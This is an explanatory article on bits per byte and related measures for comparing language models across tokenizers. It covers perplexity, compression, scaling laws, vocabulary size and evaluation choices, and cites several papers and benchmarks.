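# Bits per byte and other tokenizer-independent measures of language model capability

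## What is bits per byte, and why is perplexity not comparable between models?

Bits per byte (BPB) measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. A compressor can use those probabilities to shrink a text. BPB is the compressed length in bits divided by the original length in bytes, so a lower figure means better prediction. Researchers use BPB because the more familiar measures, training loss and perplexity, are calculated per unit of text, and that unit differs between models.

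### Tokens, log loss and perplexity

Most language models work on tokens, which are usually longer than a letter and often shorter than a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model receives it. The vocabulary size, which is the number of different tokens, can be as small as 256 for a model that reads raw bytes, and often exceeds 100,000. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and merges those that often appear next to each other into longer pieces. In an example from *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019), the sentence "The exoskeleton is generally blue" becomes nine tokens, four of them (ex, os, kel, eton) for "exoskeleton" alone. Another tokenizer would split it differently. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) measured how much token counts vary between models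 and kinds of text, and concluded that the usual rules of thumb about token length are too simple.

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its log loss, or cross-entropy, at that position is −log p. With base-2 logarithms the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and 1 gives zero. Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the sum of the log losses is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text.

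Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make that sum small over a very large body of text, producing a base model. Developers then usually apply post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), which shifts the probabilities the model gives to ordinary prose, so BPB comparisons mostly use base models.

Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the loss per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

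perplexity = exp(total log loss in nats / number of tokens)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among ten tokens. Because the average is taken per token, it depends on how many tokens the text is split into, which varies between tokenizers. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that tokenization directly affects perplexity. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* gives an extreme case, in which a model that predicts single characters can have a far lower perplexity than one that predicts words, even if it is no better at predicting the text.

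Suppose that a model gives the exoskeleton sentence a probability of 2^−30, a total log loss of 30 bits. The sentence has 5 words, 9 tokens and 33 characters, each of which takes up one byte. The same prediction then yields all of these scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per word | 2^(30/5) | 64 |
| Perplexity per token | 2^(30/9) | 10.1 |
| Perplexity per byte | 2^(30/33) | 1.88 |
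| Bits per character (BPC) | 30/33 | 0.91 |
| Bits per byte (BPB) | 30/33 | 0.91 |

Splitting text into smaller tokens lowers perplexity because it spreads the same total loss over more predictions, which are easier on average. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this effect as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

### A denominator that belongs to the text

The remedy is to keep the total and change the divisor. Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, start from the observation that the amount of information in a test set does not depend on how one segments it. The number of tokens times the bits per token must therefore equal the number of bytes times the bits per byte. Rearranged, and with the loss in nats as training software reports it, this gives

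BPB = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token in nats / ln 2)

The first factor depends only on the tokenizer and the text, and the second is the ordinary loss in bits. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) report that OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on *The Pile*, an 825 GiB training corpus, or about one token for every 3.4 bytes. A loss of 2 nats per token on that corpus would be 0.29335 × 2 / 0.693, or about 0.85 BPB.

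Sabrina Mielke, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, stated the general rule in an April 2019 blog post. Perplexities are comparable across segmentations if each model's total loss on a text is divided by a count that doesn't depend on that model's tokenizer. In *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, Mielke recalled starting the post in anger at a paper that said its results couldn't be compared with earlier work because the segmentation differed. The count doesn't have to be bytes. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) divides by the number of words, and the token count from a single tokenizer, fixed in advance for every model, would also work. On a given text, all these choices rank the models in the same order.

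Bytes are easier to count consistently than words or characters. Counting words requires a rule for where each word ends, and Gao and colleagues preferred bytes to characters because Unicode leaves it ambiguous what counts as one character. The number of bytes in a text is unambiguous under UTF-8, the standard encoding. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so bits per character (BPC) and bits per byte (BPB) agree on plain English. Accented letters and non-Latin scripts typically take two or three bytes per character, which makes BPB much lower than BPC for text written in them. This doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same text, but it makes BPB on Russian hard to compare with BPB on English.

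The rule applies only if every model predicts the whole text. Older word-based models replaced rare words with a placeholder, which is much easier to predict than the spelling of an unusual name. Mielke and colleagues therefore compared only models that could spell out any string. Nearly every published figure is also slightly too high, because a model could produce the same sentence through many different token sequences, but evaluators count only the one that the tokenizer chooses. Adding up the probabilities of all of them is infeasible.

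### Two models on WikiText-2

Taylor and McCoy, in a post on the Alignment Forum, give a case in which the correction changes the result. Their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark covers 18 base models on the test portion of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that researchers have used to measure perplexity since 2016. Before the correction, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B looked clearly better than Google's Gemma 3 27B, with a perplexity of 4.104 against 4.740. But Mixtral's tokenizer had cut the file into 328,704 tokens and Gemma's into 294,912, so Mixtral's lower average covered 11% more predictions.

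Taylor and McCoy adjust both perplexities to the token count of Meta's Llama 3, which is 288,768, by raising each one to the power of the model's own token count divided by Llama 3's. Mixtral's perplexity becomes 4.989 and Gemma's becomes 4.899, so Gemma is now ahead. Three other neighbouring pairs in their ranking change places, including Llama 3.1 8B, which overtakes Qwen 3 30B-A3B.

Converting to BPB requires the size of the file in bytes, which is hard to find. Hugging Face lists the raw test text at 1,305,092 bytes, but that includes storage overhead. It lists the version with rare words replaced at 1,270,951 bytes, while *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (2016) gives the size of that text alone as 1,256,449 bytes, so the overhead for that version is 14,502 bytes. Both versions have the same number of rows, so the overhead should be the same for the raw text, which would make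 it 1,290,590 bytes.

| | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | 4.104 | 4.740 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 1.412 | 1.556 |
| Tokens | 328,704 | 294,912 |
| Total log loss, in bits | about 669,600 | about 662,000 |
| Perplexity at 288,768 tokens | 4.989 | 4.899 |
| Tokens per byte | 0.2547 | 0.2285 |
| Bits per byte | 0.519 | 0.513 |

An error in the byte count would change both scores by the same proportion, so it would not affect their order. The token counts are also slightly imprecise. All three are exact multiples of 512, which suggests that the evaluation software worked in blocks of 512 tokens and dropped the remainder. That remainder is less than 0.2% of the file, too little to explain the 1.1% gap between the models. The reversal is therefore real on this text, but it is small, and one set of Wikipedia articles is weak evidence about which model predicts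 English better in general.

A more serious worry is that the test text may have been in the training data. WikiText-2 is public, and Wikipedia is standard training material. The Pile, for example, includes the English edition and repeats it three times in each pass over the corpus. A model can give a memorised article a very high probability, and its BPB then partly measures recall. Taylor and McCoy concede that people can game benchmarks built on public data. When Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) trained their own comparison models for *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, they removed every training document that shared a paragraph with the test set (except for code). Researchers cannot do this for a model that somebody else has already trained.

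### Scaling laws

Once models share a unit, one can ask how their loss depends on what went into them. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. A common form is

loss = E + A / C^α

where C is compute and the other three numbers come from fitting the formula to models already trained. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets the pace. With an α of 0.05, to take an invented value, ten times the compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by 11%.

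In Taylor and McCoy's data on 13 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token), ten times as many parameters went with roughly half the normalised perplexity. Halving perplexity saves one bit per token, or about 0.22 BPB at Llama's 0.224 tokens per byte. This straight-line trend cannot continue forever because it would eventually fall below zero bits, which is one reason the usual formula includes a floor. The largest model in the fit, Llama 3.1 70B, has a measured perplexity of 2.8, well below the 3.4 or so predicted by the fitted line. Memorised articles or better training could produce this gap, and the score alone cannot distinguish between them.

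Gao and colleagues found a similar regularity in BPB for GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3 on the Pile, although neither had been trained on that corpus. They had to assume the sizes of the GPT-3 models because OpenAI had not published them for the versions it offered.

### Why a predictor is a compressor

The "bits" in bits per byte are meant literally. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns any model that predicts the next symbol into a lossless compressor.

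The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. In the paper's example, the text is "AIXI" and the model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It divides this interval in the same way among the possible second symbols. The letter I has a probability of 0.6 after A, so the interval narrows to 0.09 to 0.36. Its width, 0.27, is the probability of "AI". After the last symbol, the encoder writes a binary fraction that identifies the final interval. This takes about −log2 of the interval's width in digits, so a narrower interval needs more digits. "AIXI" is encoded as the seven digits 0101010, where plain text would use 32. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text.

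When a language model is used to compress text, a symbol to which it gives probability p adds about −log2 p bits to the output, plus an overhead of no more than a bit or two for the entire text. Since −log2 p is also the symbol's log loss, minimising log loss in training is the same task as minimising the size of the compressed file. At Gemma's 0.513 BPB, the WikiText-2 file would shrink from 1.29 million bytes to about 83,000, or 6.4% of its original size. A model that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would score 8 BPB and would not make the file any smaller.

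Ordinary compression software can also be measured in BPB. Delétang and colleagues tested several compressors on enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March 2006. Gzip reduced it to 32.3% of its original size, or 2.6 BPB. Meta's Llama 2 7B reached 8.9%, or 0.71 BPB, despite having to compress the file in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. Under the same restriction, gzip reached only 48.1%. These rates, like BPB in general, exclude the size of the model. When Llama's parameters were counted as part of the compressed file, the output was 14 times as large as the original. BPB therefore measures how well a model predicts text, not how efficiently it stores it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) holds that better compression goes together with higher benchmark scores, but this is an empirical claim that the equivalence between prediction and compression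 doesn't settle.

### From bits per letter to present practice

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter, and from their guesses he estimated that printed English contains roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per letter. A BPB of 0.51 on Wikipedia does not contradict his range, because he used only 26 letters and the space, while modern test files also contain capitals, digits and punctuation, and models have far more context than his guessers had.

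Researchers who built character-level neural networks adopted the unit and called it bits per character (BPC). A standard test was enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same Wikipedia dump, with the last tenth split evenly between validation and testing. Models usually process this file byte by byte, so the "characters" are bytes and the scores are BPB under an older name. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still reports enwik8 results in BPC.

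Papers on word-level models reported perplexity per word, and their results were rarely compared with those of byte-level models. *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* made that comparison in 2016. Its byte-level network scored 1.2649 bits per byte on WikiText-2 with rare words replaced. At 5.1165 bytes per word, that is 6.47 bits per word, or a perplexity of 88.8, somewhat better than the 96.3 that Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* lists for a comparable word-level network of the time. Three years later, Choe and colleagues used the same conversion to show that a large byte-level model could match a strong word-level one on a corpus of news sentences. Both had a perplexity of 23.0 per word, or 0.874 bits per byte.

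*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) says the Pile made BPB popular, and describes a widely used evaluation program that reports BPB alongside perplexity per byte and per word. Magnusson and colleagues prefer to give every model the same vocabulary, and use BPB only when the models already exist and their vocabularies differ, as is normal when comparing published models. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* documents a current tool for such comparisons. The tool runs each model on the same documents with the model's own tokenizer, then assigns the token losses to the bytes they cover, which shows on which passages one model does worse than the other. Several recent papers call BPB "tokenizer-agnostic" or "tokenizer independent", a description that Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) reject in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*.

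## Is bits per byte neutral between tokenizers?

The usual argument for treating BPB as neutral is that no tokenizer can change the number of bytes in a text, and that model-tokenizer pairs that make the same predictions get the same BPB. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase et al., 2025) and *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni et al., 2026) both report losses in BPB to compare tokenizers fairly.

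Schaeffer and Koyejo accept both facts but argue that a tokenizer-neutral metric would also give the same score to every model that has learned nothing, which BPB does not do.

### Scoring models that have learned nothing

Before training, a language model gives roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. With V tokens, each has a probability of 1/V and costs log2 V bits, so

BPB = (tokens / bytes) × log2 V

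The loss per token of such a model is log2 V. This favours the smallest vocabulary, which is one reason loss per token is unfit for comparing tokenizers. BPB multiplies loss per token by the number of tokens per byte, which falls as the vocabulary grows because longer tokens cover the text in fewer pieces. BPB would pass the test if this fall exactly cancelled the rise in log2 V.

To check this, Schaeffer and Koyejo fitted a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer to 10 GB of English web text and counted its tokens on another 1.04 GB. BPE adds one merge at a time, so a smaller vocabulary is always the first part of any larger one. They therefore needed to fit only one tokenizer to get exact token counts for every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million.

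| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | BPB of an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 8.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 (lowest BPB) | 14.56 | 4.50 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.00 | 5.09 | 3.93 |

Enlarging the vocabulary lowers BPB up to 24,114 entries, because the number of tokens falls by a larger proportion than the bits per token rise. Beyond that, BPB increases. At a million entries, each token takes 37% more bits than at 24,114, but the text has only 12% fewer tokens. None of these models captures more about language than the others, yet their BPB differs. Delétang and colleagues had noticed something similar in trained models, where they expected the two effects to offset each other but found that compression still changed with the vocabulary.

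The favoured vocabulary size also depends on the text. It is about 8,300 for computer code, 27,000 for French and 117,000 for Russian, but only 504 for Hindi. For Chinese, the score was lowest at a million, the largest size tested. So no standard vocabulary size eliminates the preference.

Real models start out nearly uniform. Under µP, a widely used recipe for setting a model's initial weights, the departure from uniformity shrinks as the model gets wider. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's example, a model of width 4,096 starts with a loss 0.0045 bits per token higher than the uniform model's 15 bits.

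The method used to build the vocabulary matters, as well as its size. Ordinary BPE does not let a token extend across a space. SuperBPE, designed by Liu and colleagues, first learns parts of words and whole words, as BPE does. Once the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, called the transition point, SuperBPE starts merging across spaces too, so "by the way" can become a single token. In their example, a 40-byte sentence about the Milky Way takes 13 tokens under BPE and 7 under SuperBPE.

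If a BPE and a SuperBPE tokenizer each have 200,000 entries, untrained models using them have the same loss per token, but SuperBPE encodes the same text in fewer tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this gives the SuperBPE model a 0.88 BPB advantage on the English web text before training. Gemma 3 27B and Mixtral 8x7B differed by only about 0.006 BPB on WikiText-2, so if even a hundredth of that advantage remained after training, it could decide a comparison that close.

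### Why no metric has all the desirable properties

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a better formula would not solve the problem. They list three things one would want from a metric:

- Truth scores best. With the tokenizer fixed, a model whose predictions match the true distribution of texts gets a better expected score than any other.
- Same predictions, same score. Pairs that assign identical probabilities to all texts receive identical scores, even if their tokenizers divide the texts differently.
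- Untrained models tie, whatever their tokenizers.

Their theorem is that no metric has all three if the untrained models make different predictions.

A toy language shows how the proof works. Let every text consist of two letters, each either a or b. One tokenizer has the vocabulary {a, b}. The other has {a, b, ab} and always uses the token "ab" where it can. An untrained model with the first vocabulary gives each of the four possible texts a probability of 1/4. An untrained model with the second gives 1/3 to "ab", which takes one token, and 1/9 to each of the others, which take two. It wastes the remaining third on token sequences that are not valid two-letter texts. Rescaling the four probabilities so that they add up to one gives:

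| Text | Untrained, vocabulary {a, b} | Untrained, vocabulary {a, b, ab} |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| ab | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| ba | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| bb | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Now suppose that real texts follow the right-hand column, so that half of them are "ab", and that a third model uses the vocabulary {a, b, ab} but gives each text a probability of 1/4. If truth scores best, the untrained {a, b, ab} model must beat this third model, because they share a tokenizer and the untrained model's probabilities happen to be exactly right. If the same predictions get the same score, the third model must tie with the untrained {a, b} model, because both give every text a probability of 1/4. The untrained {a, b, ab} model therefore beats the untrained {a, b} model, so the untrained models do not tie. Their BPB scores are 0.90 and 1.00, respectively.

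The argument extends beyond the toy example to any two tokenizers whose untrained models predict different things, as long as a model is flexible enough to copy one set of predictions using the other tokenizer. This is possible in principle if the tokenizer is lossless, meaning that the exact text can always be recovered from its tokens. A neural network of limited size might not be able to make the copy, so the theorem applies to metrics for language models in general and doesn't settle what happens within one narrow family.

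The head start comes from what the tokenizer has absorbed from its own training text. BPE turns common strings into single tokens, so even a uniform model makes common strings likely. A tokenizer that absorbs nothing gives no advantage. Suppose it cuts text into blocks of two bytes. There are 65,536 possible blocks, so each token costs 16 bits and covers two bytes, which makes 8 BPB. With blocks of k bytes the vocabulary has 256^k entries, and

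BPB = (1/k) × log2(256^k) = 8

for every k, provided that k divides the length of the text. These untrained models all tie, as they should, since they all give every text of a given length the same probability.

BPB keeps the first two properties but doesn't give untrained pairs equal scores. Subtracting each pair's untrained score from its trained one would make them equal, but then pairs that make identical predictions would get different scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that choosing a metric means choosing which question to answer. BPB measures how few bits each pair needs to encode a text, while the subtracted version measures how far training has moved each model's score from the starting point set by its tokenizer.

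### Is the head start an error?

One can reply that the tokenizer's advantage is real. A compressor built from an untrained model with a SuperBPE tokenizer would produce a smaller file than one built from an untrained model with a BPE tokenizer. The tokenizer is part of the system that makes the prediction, so a metric that removed its contribution would mismeasure how well the system predicts. On this view, BPB fails the untrained-model test because it correctly includes the tokenizer's contribution.

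Schaeffer and Koyejo largely agree. They write that BPB "measures one thing well", the number of bits a tokenizer and model together need to encode a text, but they object to calling it tokenizer-agnostic. The reply doesn't settle whether the head start distorts comparisons between trained models, where people usually want to credit the model, its data or its architecture. Trained BPE and SuperBPE models provide the evidence on that question.

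Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same data mixture with the same compute, about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. One used a BPE tokenizer that averaged 4.46 bytes per token, and the other a SuperBPE tokenizer that averaged 6.09. Both vocabularies had 200,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would score about 3.95 BPB with BPE and 2.89 with SuperBPE, which is 1.06 better. After training, the BPE model scored 0.7465 and the SuperBPE model 0.7482, which is 0.0017 worse.

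In a broader comparison, Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 320 models with five tokenizers at a series of compute budgets and reported the lowest BPB that each tokenizer reached at each budget. The tokenizers were BPE, SuperBPE, one that reads single characters, and two versions of BPE with 75% or 90% of the vocabulary switched off to make the tokens shorter. The third column below is the score of a uniform model, calculated from the vocabulary size and the bytes per token.

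| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | BPB, untrained | BPB, 10^19 operations | BPB, 2 × 10^21 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.01 | 17.0 | 1.2678 | 0.9027 |
| BPE, 90% switched off | 3.71 | 4.6 | 1.0819 | 0.8466 |
| BPE, 75% switched off | 4.16 | 4.1 | 1.0709 | 0.8469 |
| BPE | 4.57 | 3.7 | 1.0635 | 0.8479 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 2.9 | 1.0682 | 0.8582 |

SuperBPE starts 0.85 BPB ahead of BPE but finishes behind it at every budget, by 0.005 at the smallest shown here and 0.010 at the largest. The character tokenizer starts more than 13 BPB behind BPE, but the gap shrinks to 0.20 with 10^19 training operations and to 0.055 with 200 times as many. By then, the two degraded versions of BPE have slightly overtaken the original.

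Almost none of the gap between the untrained models is visible after training, and the order differs from the one that gap would predict. This makes sense if the head start is mainly information about which strings are common, which a model can learn early from its training data. A sufficiently flexible model can learn any distribution with a lossless tokenizer, but the tokenizer makes some distributions easier to learn with a given amount of compute.

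Forcing the untrained models to tie by subtracting their starting scores gives a much worse ranking of trained models than BPB does. By this measure, the BPE model of Liu and colleagues has improved by 3.20 BPB and the SuperBPE model by 2.14, though they predict text almost equally well. The character model in the table has improved by 16.1 BPB and would rank first by a wide margin, though it is the worst predictor of the five.

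Some doubt remains about small differences, because nobody can split a gap of 0.0017 into a part due to the tokenizer's head start and a part due to learning. In smaller experiments with models of 680 million and 1.9 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues compared SuperBPE and BPE at equal parameter counts. SuperBPE was ahead after short training and behind after long training. A fading head start would produce this pattern. But SuperBPE also lets a model read more text for the same compute, which should help most when training is short, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

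The choice of what to hold equal between models can affect BPB as much as the tokenizer does. The 8-billion-parameter SuperBPE model uses about 30% less compute per byte at inference than the BPE model because its tokens are longer. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained an 11-billion-parameter SuperBPE model that matches the BPE model in training and inference compute. It scored 0.7445, slightly better than the BPE model. These scores don't show whether it is fairer to compare models of equal size or models with equal inference compute.

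When they also left out the tokens for "the", "of" and "to", SuperBPE beat BPE by 0.02 BPB. This helps show where the loss falls, but it no longer compares the models on the same text. Those tokens occur about ten times as often under BPE, because SuperBPE has usually merged the words into longer phrases, so leaving them out removes many more easy words from the BPE model's test than from the SuperBPE model's.

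Tomasz Limisiewicz of Meta replied to Schaeffer and Koyejo in a thread on X on 8 October 2026. As they quote him, he recommends measuring BPB on a held-out part of the pretraining data, where it is "a good early signal of LM performance", though "not a perfect predictor". This defends BPB as a guide to benchmark scores but does not dispute their test on untrained models. In their data, BPB correlates only weakly with benchmark scores across tokenizers, and they respond that the relationship depends on the text chosen. Across 74 tokenizers, lower BPB on the held-out mixture went with higher scores on school mathematics problems (a rank correlation of −0.65), but lower BPB on multilingual text went with lower scores on a test of English grammar.

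### The unigram-normalized loss

A rival remedy tries to correct for the vocabulary directly. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, compare each model with a unigram model, which ignores context and predicts every token according to how often it occurs overall. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, turned their measure into a loss:

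unigram-normalized loss = −(1 / tokens) × Σ log [p(token given context) / p(token)]

The ratio is the language model's probability for a token divided by the token's frequency, which is its probability under a unigram model. The loss is usually negative, and a lower value means the model gains more from context. A larger vocabulary offers more tokens to choose from, which raises the ordinary loss per token even if the model is no worse. It also raises the unigram model's loss, so dividing by the unigram probabilities is meant to cancel the effect. Tao and colleagues call the result "vocabulary-insensitive".

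Schaeffer and Koyejo show with a line of algebra that it isn't. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the formula equals

(bytes / tokens) × (BPB of the model − BPB of the unigram model)

with all quantities in bits. Both the unigram model and the number of bytes per token change with the tokenizer. Take two pairs that make the same predictions and score 0.8 BPB, and suppose, with invented figures, that one tokenizer has 4.5 bytes per token and a unigram score of 2.2 BPB, and the other has 6 bytes per token and a unigram score of 1.9. Their normalized losses are 4.5 × (0.8 − 2.2) = −6.3 and 6 × (0.8 − 1.9) = −6.6 bits per token. The second looks better although it predicts nothing better. In terms of the trilemma, the metric gives every unigram model a score of zero, so those models tie, and it pays for this by scoring identical predictions differently.

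The original argument was narrower than its later use. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, the proof by Roh and colleagues covers splitting one kind of word into two kinds, and their experiments remove rare words from a list of whole words. Neither changes where the text is cut, but replacing one BPE tokenizer with another does.

Tao and colleagues also offered as evidence a correlation of 0.989 between the normalized loss and bits per character across their trained models. But those models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary. Larger models do better on almost any measure of loss, so two metrics can rise and fall together across sizes even if they rank vocabularies completely differently. To separate the effects of size and vocabulary, Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published graph and worked out which model size each belonged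 to. Among models of the same size, where only the vocabulary varied, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When they subtracted each size's average from both metrics and pooled the points again, the correlation fell from 0.989 to 0.057. Reading values off a graph introduces some error, but shifting every point by up to a pixel changed the result by no more than about 0.01.

On these models, the normalized loss is lowest at vocabularies between about 10,000 and 48,000, depending on model size. Bits per character is lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, about 96,000, for every model size. Someone using the data to design a tokenizer would therefore choose a different vocabulary size depending on the metric.

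### How large should a vocabulary be?

Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models should have larger vocabularies. A larger vocabulary shortens the token sequence, so the model can read more text with the same compute. But each entry adds parameters, and rare tokens may appear too seldom in training for the model to learn theirs well. Tao and colleagues trained groups of models, using equal compute but different vocabulary sizes within each group. They found that the best number of vocabulary parameters grows as compute to the power 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the model's other parameters. They estimate that Meta's Llama 2 70B should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. In one test, increasing a model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens raised its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 29.1 to 32.0 with the same compute.

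One weakness of the recommendation is that it rests partly on the normalized loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo found another in the code for one of the three estimation methods, which converts characters to tokens using the vocabulary size divided by 1,000, apparently a mix-up of units. In one case that Tao and colleagues tested on benchmarks, the published method recommends a vocabulary of about 35,000 tokens, but with actual token counts it recommends about 20,000. That figure is also uncertain, because formulas that put the best size anywhere from 10,000 to 64,000 fit the data about equally well. Two other methods still support the general trend, but the exact recommendations deserve little weight.

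Limisiewicz and colleagues instead varied the length of tokens without changing the vocabulary. Most of their experiments use the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a model that reads and predicts single bytes but groups them internally into longer patches. A patch ends where the next byte is hard to predict, and they could set the average patch length anywhere from 1 to 12 bytes by adjusting the threshold for "hard". They trained 988 such models, with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

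Their first result concerns how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Training costs about six operations per parameter for each token, so

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × bytes / (bytes per token)

Longer tokens make each byte cheaper, and the experimenter can spend the saving on more text or more parameters. If tokens were the natural unit of data, all of it should go into text, since the best number of tokens would stay the same. If bytes were the natural unit, the saving should be split evenly. To find out, they fitted the formula

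best number of training bytes = constant × compute^α × (bytes per token)^β

In this formula, a β of 1 would support using tokens as the unit, and 0.5 would support bytes. The fit gave 0.479 for BLT and 0.446 for ordinary tokenizers, so bytes are close to the right unit. For English, the best models had seen about 60 bytes of training text per parameter (not counting embedding layers, which convert tokens into the model's internal numbers and back). This is about 13 tokens per parameter at 4.57 bytes per token, and about 10 at SuperBPE's 6.16. A rule for how much training text to use per parameter would therefore have to change with the tokenizer if it were stated in tokens, but hardly at all if it were stated in bytes.

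"Nearly constant" is a fair description across tokenizers, since the fitted ratio falls by only about 10% as BLT's patches grow from 1 byte to 12. It is less accurate across compute budgets for BLT, whose α of 0.475 implies that the ratio falls by about a quarter over the 400-fold range tested. With ordinary tokenizers α was 0.501, so the ratio stayed flat.

This result does not depend on whether BPB is neutral. Limisiewicz and colleagues looked for the best balance of data and parameters separately for each tokenizer. Any advantage a tokenizer had in BPB was therefore the same for all the models being compared, and could not change which balance was best.

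The ratio varies between languages when each has its own model. It is about 58 bytes per parameter for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian and Hindi, whose scripts use more bytes to express the same content. To test this explanation, the researchers padded English text with dummy bytes to twice its length. The best ratio rose from 62 to 91 and the BPB fell from 0.960 to 0.492, although the padding added no information.

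Tao and colleagues recommend larger vocabularies, and therefore longer tokens, as compute grows, but Limisiewicz and colleagues find that the best token length falls slowly. For BLT, it drops from 3.69 bytes at 10^20 operations to 3.33 at 2 × 10^21. In the raw results, patches of 4 bytes beat patches of 2 by 0.015 BPB at the smallest budget in the paper's tables and by less than 0.001 at the largest. The trend is steeper with ordinary tokenizers, and at the largest budget BPE did marginally better with 90% of its vocabulary switched off.

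This comparison is between different token lengths, so a lower starting BPB at some lengths could in principle distort it. The BLT experiments largely rule that out. BLT always predicts single bytes, so an untrained BLT with uniform predictions scores 8 BPB at any patch length, yet the best patch length still falls as compute increases.

Schaeffer and Koyejo complain that the two papers contradict each other without explaining why, but Limisiewicz and colleagues offer three explanations in an appendix. One is that, in the experiments of Tao and colleagues, longer tokens require a larger vocabulary and therefore larger embedding layers, which add proportionally more compute to a small model than to a large one. That difference alone would make larger vocabularies more suitable for larger models. This is plausible because, with BPE, the embedding layers account for 73% of the compute per byte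 in the smallest model that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained, and 7% in the largest.

Another explanation is that experiments limited to ordinary BPE cover too narrow a range of token lengths. By their estimate, ordinary BPE yields only about 3 to 4.5 bytes per token, so the loss may improve as tokens lengthen within that range and worsen only beyond it.

The remaining difference is how the two groups measured loss. Text is easier to predict when the model sees more of the preceding text. Tao and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens of context, which is more bytes for a model with longer tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues gave every model 8,192 bytes. Matching contexts in tokens favours large vocabularies, and dividing the loss by bytes afterwards does not undo this. It may help explain why the largest vocabulary had the lowest bits per character at every model size in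 Tao and colleagues' data. Rescoring those models with equal contexts in bytes would show how much of the conflict comes from the evaluation and how much from the resources the vocabulary uses.

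## Can bits per byte be measured fairly on every kind of model?

Several choices by the evaluator change BPB without changing the model. These include how much preceding text the model receives, how long documents are handled, how bytes are counted, and which test text is used. Some kinds of model are also harder to measure because the probability they give to a text is difficult to calculate or unavailable.

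### Context length and long documents

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so evaluators often cut a long text into blocks and score each one separately. The first token of a block then has no context, and the average token has only half a block. Parameter Golf, a 2026 OpenAI contest to reach the lowest BPB with a very small model, started with this method, using blocks of 1,024 tokens. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed the submissions and found that a sliding window lowered BPB by 0.032 without changing the model. Evaluators move the window forward 64 tokens at a time and score only the newest 64, so each scored token has about 960 tokens of context. This takes 16 times as many passes through the model. The reduction is about five times the BPB gap between Gemma 3 27B and Mixtral 8x7B on WikiText-2.

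More context can keep lowering BPB over much longer stretches of text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic data, which has to learn each language from the text in its context. On Wikipedia in six languages, its loss started at 8 BPB and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 BPB after a million bytes. Ordinary models also improve with more context, but far less, because they already know the language. A fair comparison therefore gives every model the same number of bytes of context, as Limisiewicz and colleagues did. Letting each model use its own maximum is also reasonable, because a long context is a real advantage, but the score then reflects both how well the model predicts and how much context it can use.

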